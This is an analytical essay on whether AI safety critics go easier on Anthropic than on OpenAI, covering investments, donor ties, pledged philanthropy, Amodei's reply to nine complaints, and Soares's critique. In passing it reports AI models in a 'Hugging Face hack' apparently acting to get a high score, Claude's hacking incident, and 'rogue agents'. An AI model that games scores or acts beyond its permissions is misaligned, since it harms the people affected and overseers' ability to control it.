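In an essay on LessWrong, Remmelt Ellen argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI in the name of safety and that the safety community, including its billionaires, had helped them. Tallinn upvoted the essay and replied in the comments, where he corrected its claim that Bankman-Fried had joined the first funding round and addressed a criticism he often hears, that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it.

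Tallinn thinks his critics usually exaggerate how much his money sped up AI development. But he called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, on which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor may make no difference, but a hundred who each invest for that reason might. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety" and said he was open to improving it. Any better policy would have to take into account that prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, that he can give more when he is richer, and that his giving matters most if AI advances quickly.

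He didn't think Anthropic would have been harder to start without him and Moskovitz, though their names might have helped it recruit. Before investing, he had worried about seeming to endorse the company and discussed this on a call with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Looking back, it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

Tallinn defends the investment candidly, but he doesn't address whether owning the shares made him, or the people he funds, softer on Anthropic. His point that he can give more when he is richer describes the conflict of interest. If a rise in AI shares pays for more safety work, people who do that work have a reason to want those shares to rise.

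Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly didn't want to signal approval or take part in something he thought increased the danger, but he also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in the company's favour. His caution is sensible, but it doesn't show that the people who did invest became biased.

### Family, colleagues and job listings

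Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in early 2025, and he led the work on version 3.0 of its RSP. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025, after almost seven years, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He had led the team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, including how soon powerful AI would arrive and how bad it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said he was speaking only for himself but had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

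Safety researchers, including Jan Leike, have also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. One forum commenter thought that most of OpenAI's former safety team had gone there. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Critics of Anthropic who go to such events will meet its employees and perhaps its recruiters.

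80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, has steered people towards both companies. After ChatGPT came out, Ellen complained to its staff that its "handpicked" job board listed IT support and general software engineering jobs at OpenAI, and product manager and prompt engineer jobs at Anthropic. He wanted the board to warn applicants about the companies' conduct. Nine months later, it had removed one of the jobs he flagged, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than the original listing had. 80,000 Hours still described Anthropic as an AI safety company, much as Anthropic describes itself.

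A more recent commenter thought 80,000 Hours mostly listed jobs with at least a loose connection to safety. Either way, its job board listed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better evidence that the community was comfortable with AI companies in general than that it favoured one of them.

### The same circle once backed OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy got a board seat for Karnofsky but no shares. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage work on alignment. Open Philanthropy believed that close involvement with a leading AI company was one of the best ways to reduce the risk from AI.

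The page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication.

Critics raised this problem immediately. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy was "aligning itself socially with OpenAI" and that the grant's main effect was to let the two organizations validate each other. By Hoffman's count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. People now say something similar about the community and Anthropic, and some members of the same household were involved in both cases.

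If ties make critics lenient, the community should have been soft on OpenAI until about 2021, when people it had ties to left for Anthropic, and softer on Anthropic after that. Its criticism of OpenAI did get much louder in the following years, but OpenAI also released ChatGPT and became much more commercial, so the timing doesn't show whether the change in ties was the cause. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, fell out with OpenAI's leaders anyway as the company became more of a business.

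Safety groups could come to depend on OpenAI's wealth as well as Anthropic's. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation had a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion on paper. An early round of grants to nonprofits working on civic engagement and job training totaled $40.5 million, an amount that the head of one California foundation called embarrassingly small. The Foundation planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and one of its main areas is resilience to AI risks.

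Many of OpenAI's best-known critics used to work there, including Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leike. Those who then joined Anthropic had a new employer that could benefit from their criticism, but the others didn't. Former employees may also still own OpenAI shares, as Richard Ngo did when he defended Anthropic against accusations he considered sloppy.

### The money still to come

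Before 2026, little of the money for AI safety came from selling Anthropic shares. Most came from the fortune Moskovitz had made at Facebook. That may soon change. Canelakes sets out what people connected to Anthropic have promised to give:

| Source | Approximate value | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's match | $23 billion, plus $53 billion | Spring 2027 for many employees |
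| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | No timetable announced |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | Up to a year after the sale for most shares |

The co-founders' figure uses the sale price of $83 a share. The others assume about $95, and the price has already fallen below that. The co-founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and Anthropic's prospectus describes such pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, since much of it may go to global health or other causes. But even 1 percent of the $76 billion in staff pledges and matching shares would be $760 million, about 20 times the $36.6 million that Coefficient Giving granted to Redwood Research in November 2025.

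AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) identifies Coefficient Giving as especially well placed to direct the donations that may follow the IPO. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said his organisation also shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which has hired away one of his colleagues. This is true but not very reassuring, because Coefficient Giving's co-founder works at Anthropic and its main donor invested there.

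Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A group could satisfy the rule and still know that its biggest donors would lose money if it published a damning review.

Groups differ on whether to accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff as of March 2026. The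 Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no money from leading AI companies or their employees, but Transformer has disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

### From a tie to an effect

If money made critics lenient, groups that received it would criticise Anthropic less than similar groups that didn't. A drop in a group's criticism after a grant would be stronger evidence, and its criticism of OpenAI could serve as a control. Suppose a group published ten critical articles about each company in the year before Anthropic employees funded it, and then four about Anthropic and nine about OpenAI in the year after. Being busier might explain one fewer article about each company, but not the further drop of five for Anthropic. Anthropic could also have had a quieter year, so a researcher would need to check whether groups that got no grant criticised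 it less too.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for these companies. The closest thing to testimony is a comment by a newcomer to the field, who had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety laws because of the possible effect on Anthropic. The allegation is serious but secondhand, and the comment includes no names or examples.

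Several known cases count against a simple link between money and silence. Moskovitz told the Times on the day Anthropic's shares began trading that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, yet its leaders signed the MisAnthropic Statement. The Center for AI Safety organised that statement, as Constantin reported, just when the expected donations had become most valuable and most widely known, and when a group hoping for a share of them had the most to lose.

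Redwood also doesn't fit the theory well. Its largest known grant came from a funder with close ties to Anthropic. In August 2026, it could have explained the Hugging Face hack in the way that made OpenAI look worst, but it settled on one of the less frightening explanations, that the models had been trying to get a high score.

Other cases fit the theory better. Karnofsky, whose ties are about as close as anyone's, wrote the fullest defence of dropping the pause commitment, but it was his job to defend it. Holly Elmore, one of Anthropic's fiercest critics, runs PauseAI US, which Coefficient Giving doesn't fund. She has said this is because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her case alone doesn't show whether the funder punished her criticism or just thinks that campaigning for a pause is a poor strategy, or whether being passed over made her angrier.

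Her complaint does suggest how money could matter without changing anyone's mind. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from Anthropic would fund technical research and leave campaigners against AI development without money. In a few years, the field would then have many more people comfortable with Anthropic, even if no individual critic had softened. The original poster broadly agreed and urged other donors to support advocacy instead. Comparing the same critics over time would miss this effect, because the funding would change who can afford to remain a critic.

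The Next Web makes the related argument that outside scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the share prices of AI companies. This is plausible, but the money would come from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is a reason to expect leniency towards the whole industry rather than towards Anthropic in particular.

### Complaining in private

People with friends at a company can take a complaint to them before publishing it, or instead. During the fight over SB 1047, one LessWrong writer prepared a document for Anthropic's employees because the writer found the company's lobbying hard to interpret charitably. The writer also asked employees at a social event about Moskovitz's belief that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, and some said it had never been an explicit commitment. The writer meant to turn the document into a public post but didn't get round to it, and eventually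 pasted one section into a comment under Ellen's essay.

Even Ellen, who is unsympathetic to the AI companies, first wrote to 80,000 Hours privately and said he would prefer to keep the matter private. He asked for a response within two weeks and went public only after nine months. Although he wasn't being lenient, anyone counting public criticism would have missed his until then.

Private criticism can work better than a public attack, because people find it easier to change course out of public view. Open Philanthropy relied on much the same reasoning when it took a seat on OpenAI's board. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone made a private complaint, how strongly they put it, or whether the company listened. If critics have more friends at Anthropic, they will tend to warn Anthropic privately and OpenAI publicly, and OpenAI will suffer more damage for the same conduct. Critics could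 reduce this problem by later disclosing what they raised in private and what came of it.

### Shared beliefs and broken friendships

Agreement with Anthropic's strategy may lead some people to invest in the company, work there and defend it. Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, while someone who thinks they are well beyond those methods will find the situation grim. A commenter on Ellen's essay supported the first view, arguing that keeping worried people out of AI companies would slow progress only a little and would leave the work to people who cared less.

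Someone who believes this will judge Anthropic mildly without being paid to, so researchers would need to compare people who hold the same views about strategy but have different ties. The belief doesn't automatically favour Anthropic, since Open Philanthropy acted on a version of it when it chose to fund OpenAI. Interests can also shape beliefs, and an employee with millions of dollars in shares may find the case for staying more convincing than it is. At least one Anthropic employee seems to have been aware of this risk. In reply to Ellen, the employee described having written down personal conditions for quitting and a rule not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

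Ties can also make critics harsher, since people often judge an offender from their own group more severely than an outsider. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described how prominent safety figures once sympathetic to the company broke with it as the share sale approached. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models there, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In 2025, Adler had been much milder about OpenAI's safety framework, even though he used to work there.

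The theory that ties matter can't be tested if it explains a friend's silence as leniency and a friend's anger as disappointment, because it would then fit any behaviour. A useful test requires specifying in advance when to expect each. For instance, we might expect friends to be gentle about disputed decisions and severe about clear breaches. The anger over the pause commitment fits that prediction, but several of the angriest critics, including Yudkowsky, weren't disappointed friends.

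## Does Anthropic's record justify gentler treatment?

Some people who have no ties to Anthropic go easier on it than on OpenAI because they think it has behaved better. The best version of their argument is that a company that has repeatedly given up money or political favour to make AI safer probably cares more about safety than one that hasn't. When it then does something that could have an innocent or a guilty explanation, the innocent one is somewhat more likely to be true. This reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic being a good company. People reason the same way about colleagues and plumbers, and they usually aren't being unfair.

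The argument works only if Anthropic actually gave things up. In a public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode in October 2026, Dario Amodei listed what he said the company had given up.

### Nine complaints and a reply

After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Calvin asked what Anthropic even was and listed nine things from the past year that troubled him. Mowshowitz published the list and summarised Amodei's answers.

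| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house team to design chips | Ordinary business, and older than his call for companies to pace AI development |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | The same |
| Huge internal spending on computing to speed up AI research | The same |
| Dropping the promise to pause, in version 3.0 of the RSP | The company needed flexibility |
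| Being first to add a weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding about models used inside the company | The same |
| Telling Congress that Claude's hacking came from misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew | Could have been handled better |
| Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" after accords at the White House | The same |
| Offering Congress a bill that would override state laws and make dangerous models very hard to block | The same |

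Amodei also disagreed with the list's overall point. He said many of the items followed from Anthropic's longstanding "race to the top" strategy, which aims to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. In his experience, this works far better when Anthropic is at the frontier. He said Calvin's examples were "far outweigh[ed]" by choices Anthropic made the same year that helped safety but hurt it commercially. These included support for SB 53, strict biological filters, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also counted a policy essay, the company's long safety reports and its promise to give 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

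Calvin's facts mostly hold up. Anthropic confirmed its chip plans in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). *AI: Anthropic & OpenAI Use AI to Design AI Chips* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was telling investors that its 15-person chip team already used Claude for design work. It also reports that OpenAI had designed a chip called Jalapeño with help from its own models, so the complaint applies to both companies.

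Calvin may have been too cautious on computing power. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's chip contracts at $800 billion, though this total and Calvin's may not count the same deals. Downing also reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development. The research and development spending presumably also covers safety research and the training of ordinary new models, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on using AI to speed up AI research.

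Amodei is right that a company can't be blamed for failing to follow advice it hadn't yet given. But Anthropic kept the contracts and the chip team after he called for pacing, and it was still advertising the chip team to investors in November. The "ordinary business" defence is also odd, because whether Anthropic is an ordinary business is the question in dispute.

His answer to the last three complaints was more candid. He took responsibility for them, although he seemed to think that a company that made no such mistakes would be getting something else wrong. That is sensible in general, but all three mistakes favoured Anthropic. One made its models look safer, another justified staying in the lead, and the third would have made it harder for the government to stop its models. Honest mistakes should sometimes go against a company's interests. However, three is a tiny sample. If each mistake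 were equally likely to help or hurt the company, all three would help it one time in eight, and Calvin was hardly looking for mistakes that hurt Anthropic's business.

### What did the good choices cost?

The dispute with the Pentagon is Amodei's best example. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a fight over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Months later, a senior Pentagon official still called Anthropic the AI company most hostile to the "warfighter". A company that only wanted to look responsible could have done so with less harm to itself.

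Yet Anthropic did well that spring. Its valuation reached $965 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI's, and Axios argued that the stubbornness that had isolated the company had also helped it take the lead. The stand still has some value as evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have known how it would turn out, but critics shouldn't imagine that the company's principles left it short of money.

Anthropic's support for export controls is weaker evidence of its motives. Anthropic loses sales by refusing Chinese customers, but limits on chip exports also hold back Chinese developers, whose cheap downloadable models compete with Claude. The limits could still be good policy, but a company that cared only about profit might support them too.

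Anthropic lost political favour by supporting state AI laws. David Sacks was still attacking the company in August 2026, when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But the damage to Anthropic was mostly political, since SB 53 required the company to change little of what it did.

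The biological filters are the most awkward item. Amodei said Anthropic had made them strict because trials of how much its models could help someone build a weapon had produced worrying results, and because it had seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse. This strictness was a real sacrifice, since paying customers had complained about excessive refusals. However, for about half of the year Amodei was describing, the filters blocked nothing on the platforms used by Anthropic's contractors. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known, so the gap is evidence about the company's competence rather than against its intentions.

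Some costs don't belong on the list. In the summer of 2026, the White House pointed out a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government responded with export controls that forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. That must have been expensive, but people wouldn't usually call it a sacrifice for safety, because Anthropic was arguing that the danger was smaller than the government thought.

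Mowshowitz thought that legitimate considerations had forced several of Anthropic's decisions, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. He didn't regard any of Amodei's choices as a nefarious scheme.

OpenAI has made sacrifices too, especially since the Hugging Face hack. It held up work on Astra and paused some training. In November it also published figures on how its pretraining (the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) had improved over time, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. OpenAI asked other developers to publish theirs and suggested using the figures to pace the industry. Rivals can learn from these figures, so publishing them puts OpenAI at some disadvantage, though it would also gain if its rivals agreed.

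| Type of choice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model | Kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release | Delayed some work on Astra, then limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers |
| Slowing training | Paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| Refusing a powerful customer | Rejected the Pentagon's terms and was blacklisted | No comparable public dispute |
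| Supporting binding rules | Endorsed SB 53 before it passed | Asked California to accept its existing commitments instead |
| Revealing information | Long system cards and Risk Reports | System cards, a detailed report on the hack, and pretraining figures |

Anthropic's record is better, mostly because of the Pentagon and SB 53. The two companies look much closer on holding back models and slowing training, where OpenAI made its largest sacrifices in August 2026. Critics had good reason to trust Anthropic more in the spring, but that difference in trust should have shrunk by the autumn. The comparison may also favor Anthropic because no OpenAI executive appears to have listed the company's good deeds as Amodei did for Anthropic. A chief executive defending his company remembers more of its good deeds than its critics do.

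### Predictions and verdicts

Suppose two companies each announce that a safeguard is running on a new model, and outsiders can't yet check. Nine of the first company's last ten such assurances proved true, compared with six of the second company's last ten. A critic who is 90 percent confident in the first company's claim and 60 percent confident in the second's isn't favouring either company, because the critic is predicting whether each claim is true, and past conduct is the best guide available.

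Then logs come out showing that both safeguards were off. Both companies have made a false statement, and the critic should say so in the same terms. The first company's better history was a reason to expect its statement to be true, but it was false. It may even have done more damage than the second company's, because more people had relied on it.

The critic should also update both records. The first company has now told the truth nine times out of eleven (82 percent) and the second six times out of eleven (55 percent). Someone who still expects the first company to tell the truth 90 percent of the time is relying on something other than its record. Trust based on a record falls when the record gets worse, so a practical way to distinguish it from leniency is to check whether the critic's trust has fallen.

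A good history can still affect what critics ask for. Courts may give a first-time thief a lighter sentence because the offence seems less likely to happen again, even though the theft is no less serious. A critic could ask Anthropic for a correction and OpenAI for an outside audit after identical failures, if OpenAI had failed that way several times before. The critic would need to give this reason and swap the demands if the companies' histories were swapped.

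People can also judge a company as a whole, as both Calvin and Amodei were partly doing. Good choices can then offset bad ones in the overall judgment, but they don't change what the bad ones were. Standing up to the Pentagon, for example, didn't shorten an eleven-month gap in the biological filters, and Calvin's list and Amodei's could both be accurate.

A record also supports predictions only about similar behaviour. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will sometimes refuse a customer or annoy a government. Critics mostly need to predict other things, such as whether it will admit that a test result is bad, keep a promise that becomes expensive, or tell legislators the same things it tells the public. Refusing the Pentagon is only weak evidence about these.

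### The company that would not push the frontier

In Anthropic's early years, many people in the safety community believed it would build models good enough for safety research and leave it to others to push the frontier of AI capabilities. This belief answered the obvious objection to a safety company joining the race, so comparing it with what Anthropic did is a good test of whether the early trust was justified.

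It is hard to establish who promised what. Ruben Bloom heard about the alleged commitment from employees in 2022, and Dustin Moskovitz believed it was company policy. Mowshowitz believed it too, and recalled that many people had said so "with various wordings and degrees of commitment attached". Oliver Habryka, who thinks Anthropic broke a promise, acknowledged that most of the evidence is private and therefore ambiguous to outsiders. Robert Long suggested that the idea didn't strictly follow from Anthropic's official position but was a strong impression that the company gave and benefited from.

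Forum commenters had the same disagreement. One said that Anthropic employees had agreed this was the implication, but thought it bad form to name them. Another replied that an implication is far from a commitment, and that the main cause could have been wishful thinking in the safety community, including among members who worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic approached the frontier gradually. When it announced Claude 3 in 2024, one EA Forum user dismissed the launch as advertising, arguing that slightly better scores on a few selected measures, a year after GPT-4, would hardly speed up the race. This was reasonable at the time. By early 2026, Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, were "very clearly the frontier". That November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described OpenAI's newest model as equal to Claude Fable 5.2 on one capabilities index and three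 points behind it on another.

People who trusted the assurance were wrong about what would happen. The public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, but the company let a misunderstanding stand that was useful to it. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should at least have known what people believed and that they were making major life decisions based on it. He saw no sign that anyone had corrected them.

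Amodei's reply to Calvin makes this look somewhat worse. If Anthropic's strategy has for many years depended on leading by example, and works much better at the frontier, its leaders had a reason to expect to reach it. But Amodei described the advantage of being at the frontier as a lesson he had learned repeatedly, so he may not have seen it clearly in 2022. A company can also be at the frontier without pushing it, if it only matches its rivals. An employee could have meant the modest version while a listener heard the stronger one.

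OpenAI had disappointed people in a similar way. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the community had backed OpenAI and encouraged people to work there, that the company then violated most of its safety commitments, and that the community repeated the mistake with Anthropic. It is an exaggeration to say that Anthropic violated most of its commitments. But informal assurances about the future did not reliably predict what either company would do, so critics have little reason to accept them more readily from Anthropic.

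Some of the goodwill towards Anthropic may not have come from its record. Another forum user suspected that many newcomers to AI safety felt positive about the company by default, because of its association with effective altruism. If so, a better record would justify their trust only by luck, since they didn't base their trust on it.

Mowshowitz's distinction between AI companies that take a particular stand now and those that promise to take one later fits this history well. He said he had much more hope for the first kind, and he gave Anthropic real credit for its confrontation with the Pentagon. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice. The closest Anthropic has come is the pause it disclosed in August, which lasted several weeks and covered only some of its training.

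### Judged by its own ideals

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nate Soares applied a stricter test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), judging the company by what its leaders say they believe. This is the most careful version of the higher-bar explanation, because Soares doesn't ask Anthropic to accept his own much gloomier views.

Soares notes that the people who run AI companies often admit there is a considerable chance of superintelligence wiping out humanity. They say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure whether joining the race for this reason is moral, or whether being paid billions of dollars changes anything. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence also takes on a greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances"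 that supposedly make it necessary. He thinks Anthropic isn't doing this, and he calls its communications slimy.

His example of the communications is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. His resignation post, which Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, had blamed both companies, and Amodei could fairly have said so. It is also strange that Amodei found the question difficult, since he has given numerical estimates of the danger before.

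Soares's charge about changing the circumstances is harder to assess. Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. It has also proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration screens aircraft. That is more than most companies have done, but Anthropic's draft bill left out pacing. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* similarly criticized an Amodei essay that proposed starting with transparency and leaving binding rules for later, calling this a "negligently risky bet" if his warnings are right.

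No company will ever meet the standard of "everything in your power" either, so it can't separate the better companies from the worse. Soares could reply that Anthropic isn't close enough to meeting it for the difference to matter.

Holding people only to their own stated beliefs can be unfair. If two chief executives build equally dangerous models and do equally little to slow the race, but one puts the chance of human extinction at 25 percent and the other at 1 percent, the first behaves far worse by their own standards. But if the critic thinks the true figure is at least 25 percent, the second is creating the same danger and badly underestimating it, perhaps because they benefit from the error. A critic who condemns only the first, for inconsistency, overlooks the second's negligence.

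The fair approach is to make both criticisms wherever they apply. Soares's premise covers AI companies in general, and OpenAI's leaders have also warned that AI could do great harm, so his argument applies to them too. Writing an essay about Anthropic on the day of its share sale isn't a double standard. It would be one if Soares excused OpenAI for racing after similar warnings, but he doesn't do so in his argument.

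Amodei also has a possible defence, because a person can consistently believe that AI is very dangerous and that one company's withdrawal wouldn't make anyone safer. One forum commenter, who stopped advancing AI about ten years ago, found it hard to estimate how much difference that had made. Another thought that ordinary professional ethics settles the matter, because engineers in other fields shouldn't keep shipping a product if their chief executive gives it a double-digit chance of killing everyone. Soares mostly avoids this dispute by asking what Anthropic does about the race, rather than whether it should be in it.

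A more basic problem with judging Anthropic by its own plan is that its critics disagree about what the plan is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that it would finish the race and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action decisive enough to secure the future. Other critics accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI systems, and Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan.

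CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead to use, and the near tie between the two companies' newest models in November makes that doubt reasonable. If Anthropic wants people to judge it by its own ideals instead of by their guesses, it would help to say what it would do with a lead and how large a lead it would need to do it.

### Better than the rest, and not good enough

CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but writes that its models are "obviously" better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz similarly considers Anthropic the best company available but still insufficient, because he thinks its safety culture is relatively strong but inadequate.

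Someone choosing where to work or which company's model to buy needs to know which company is better, but a legislator deciding whether to let any of them build superintelligence needs to know whether the best one is good enough. The legislator could consistently prefer one company to another and still prohibit both from building it.

Much of what looks like leniency or severity comes from confusing comparative judgments with absolute ones. A person who calls Anthropic the most responsible AI company hasn't excused anything it has done. Zach Stein-Perlman ranked it first on safety and still made demands of it in *Asks for Anthropic*, which he conceived more to help AI companies improve than to hold them accountable. Similarly, someone who calls Anthropic unsafe hasn't said that OpenAI is better.

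The important mistake is judging one company by its rank among competitors and the other by an absolute standard. Some critics answer complaints about Anthropic with "the others are worse" but call OpenAI's conduct simply unacceptable. The reverse also happens, when someone condemns Anthropic for falling short of what superintelligence demands but praises OpenAI for improving on last year. Either critic could be right about every individual fact, but asking them to rate both companies on both scales would show whether they were being consistent.
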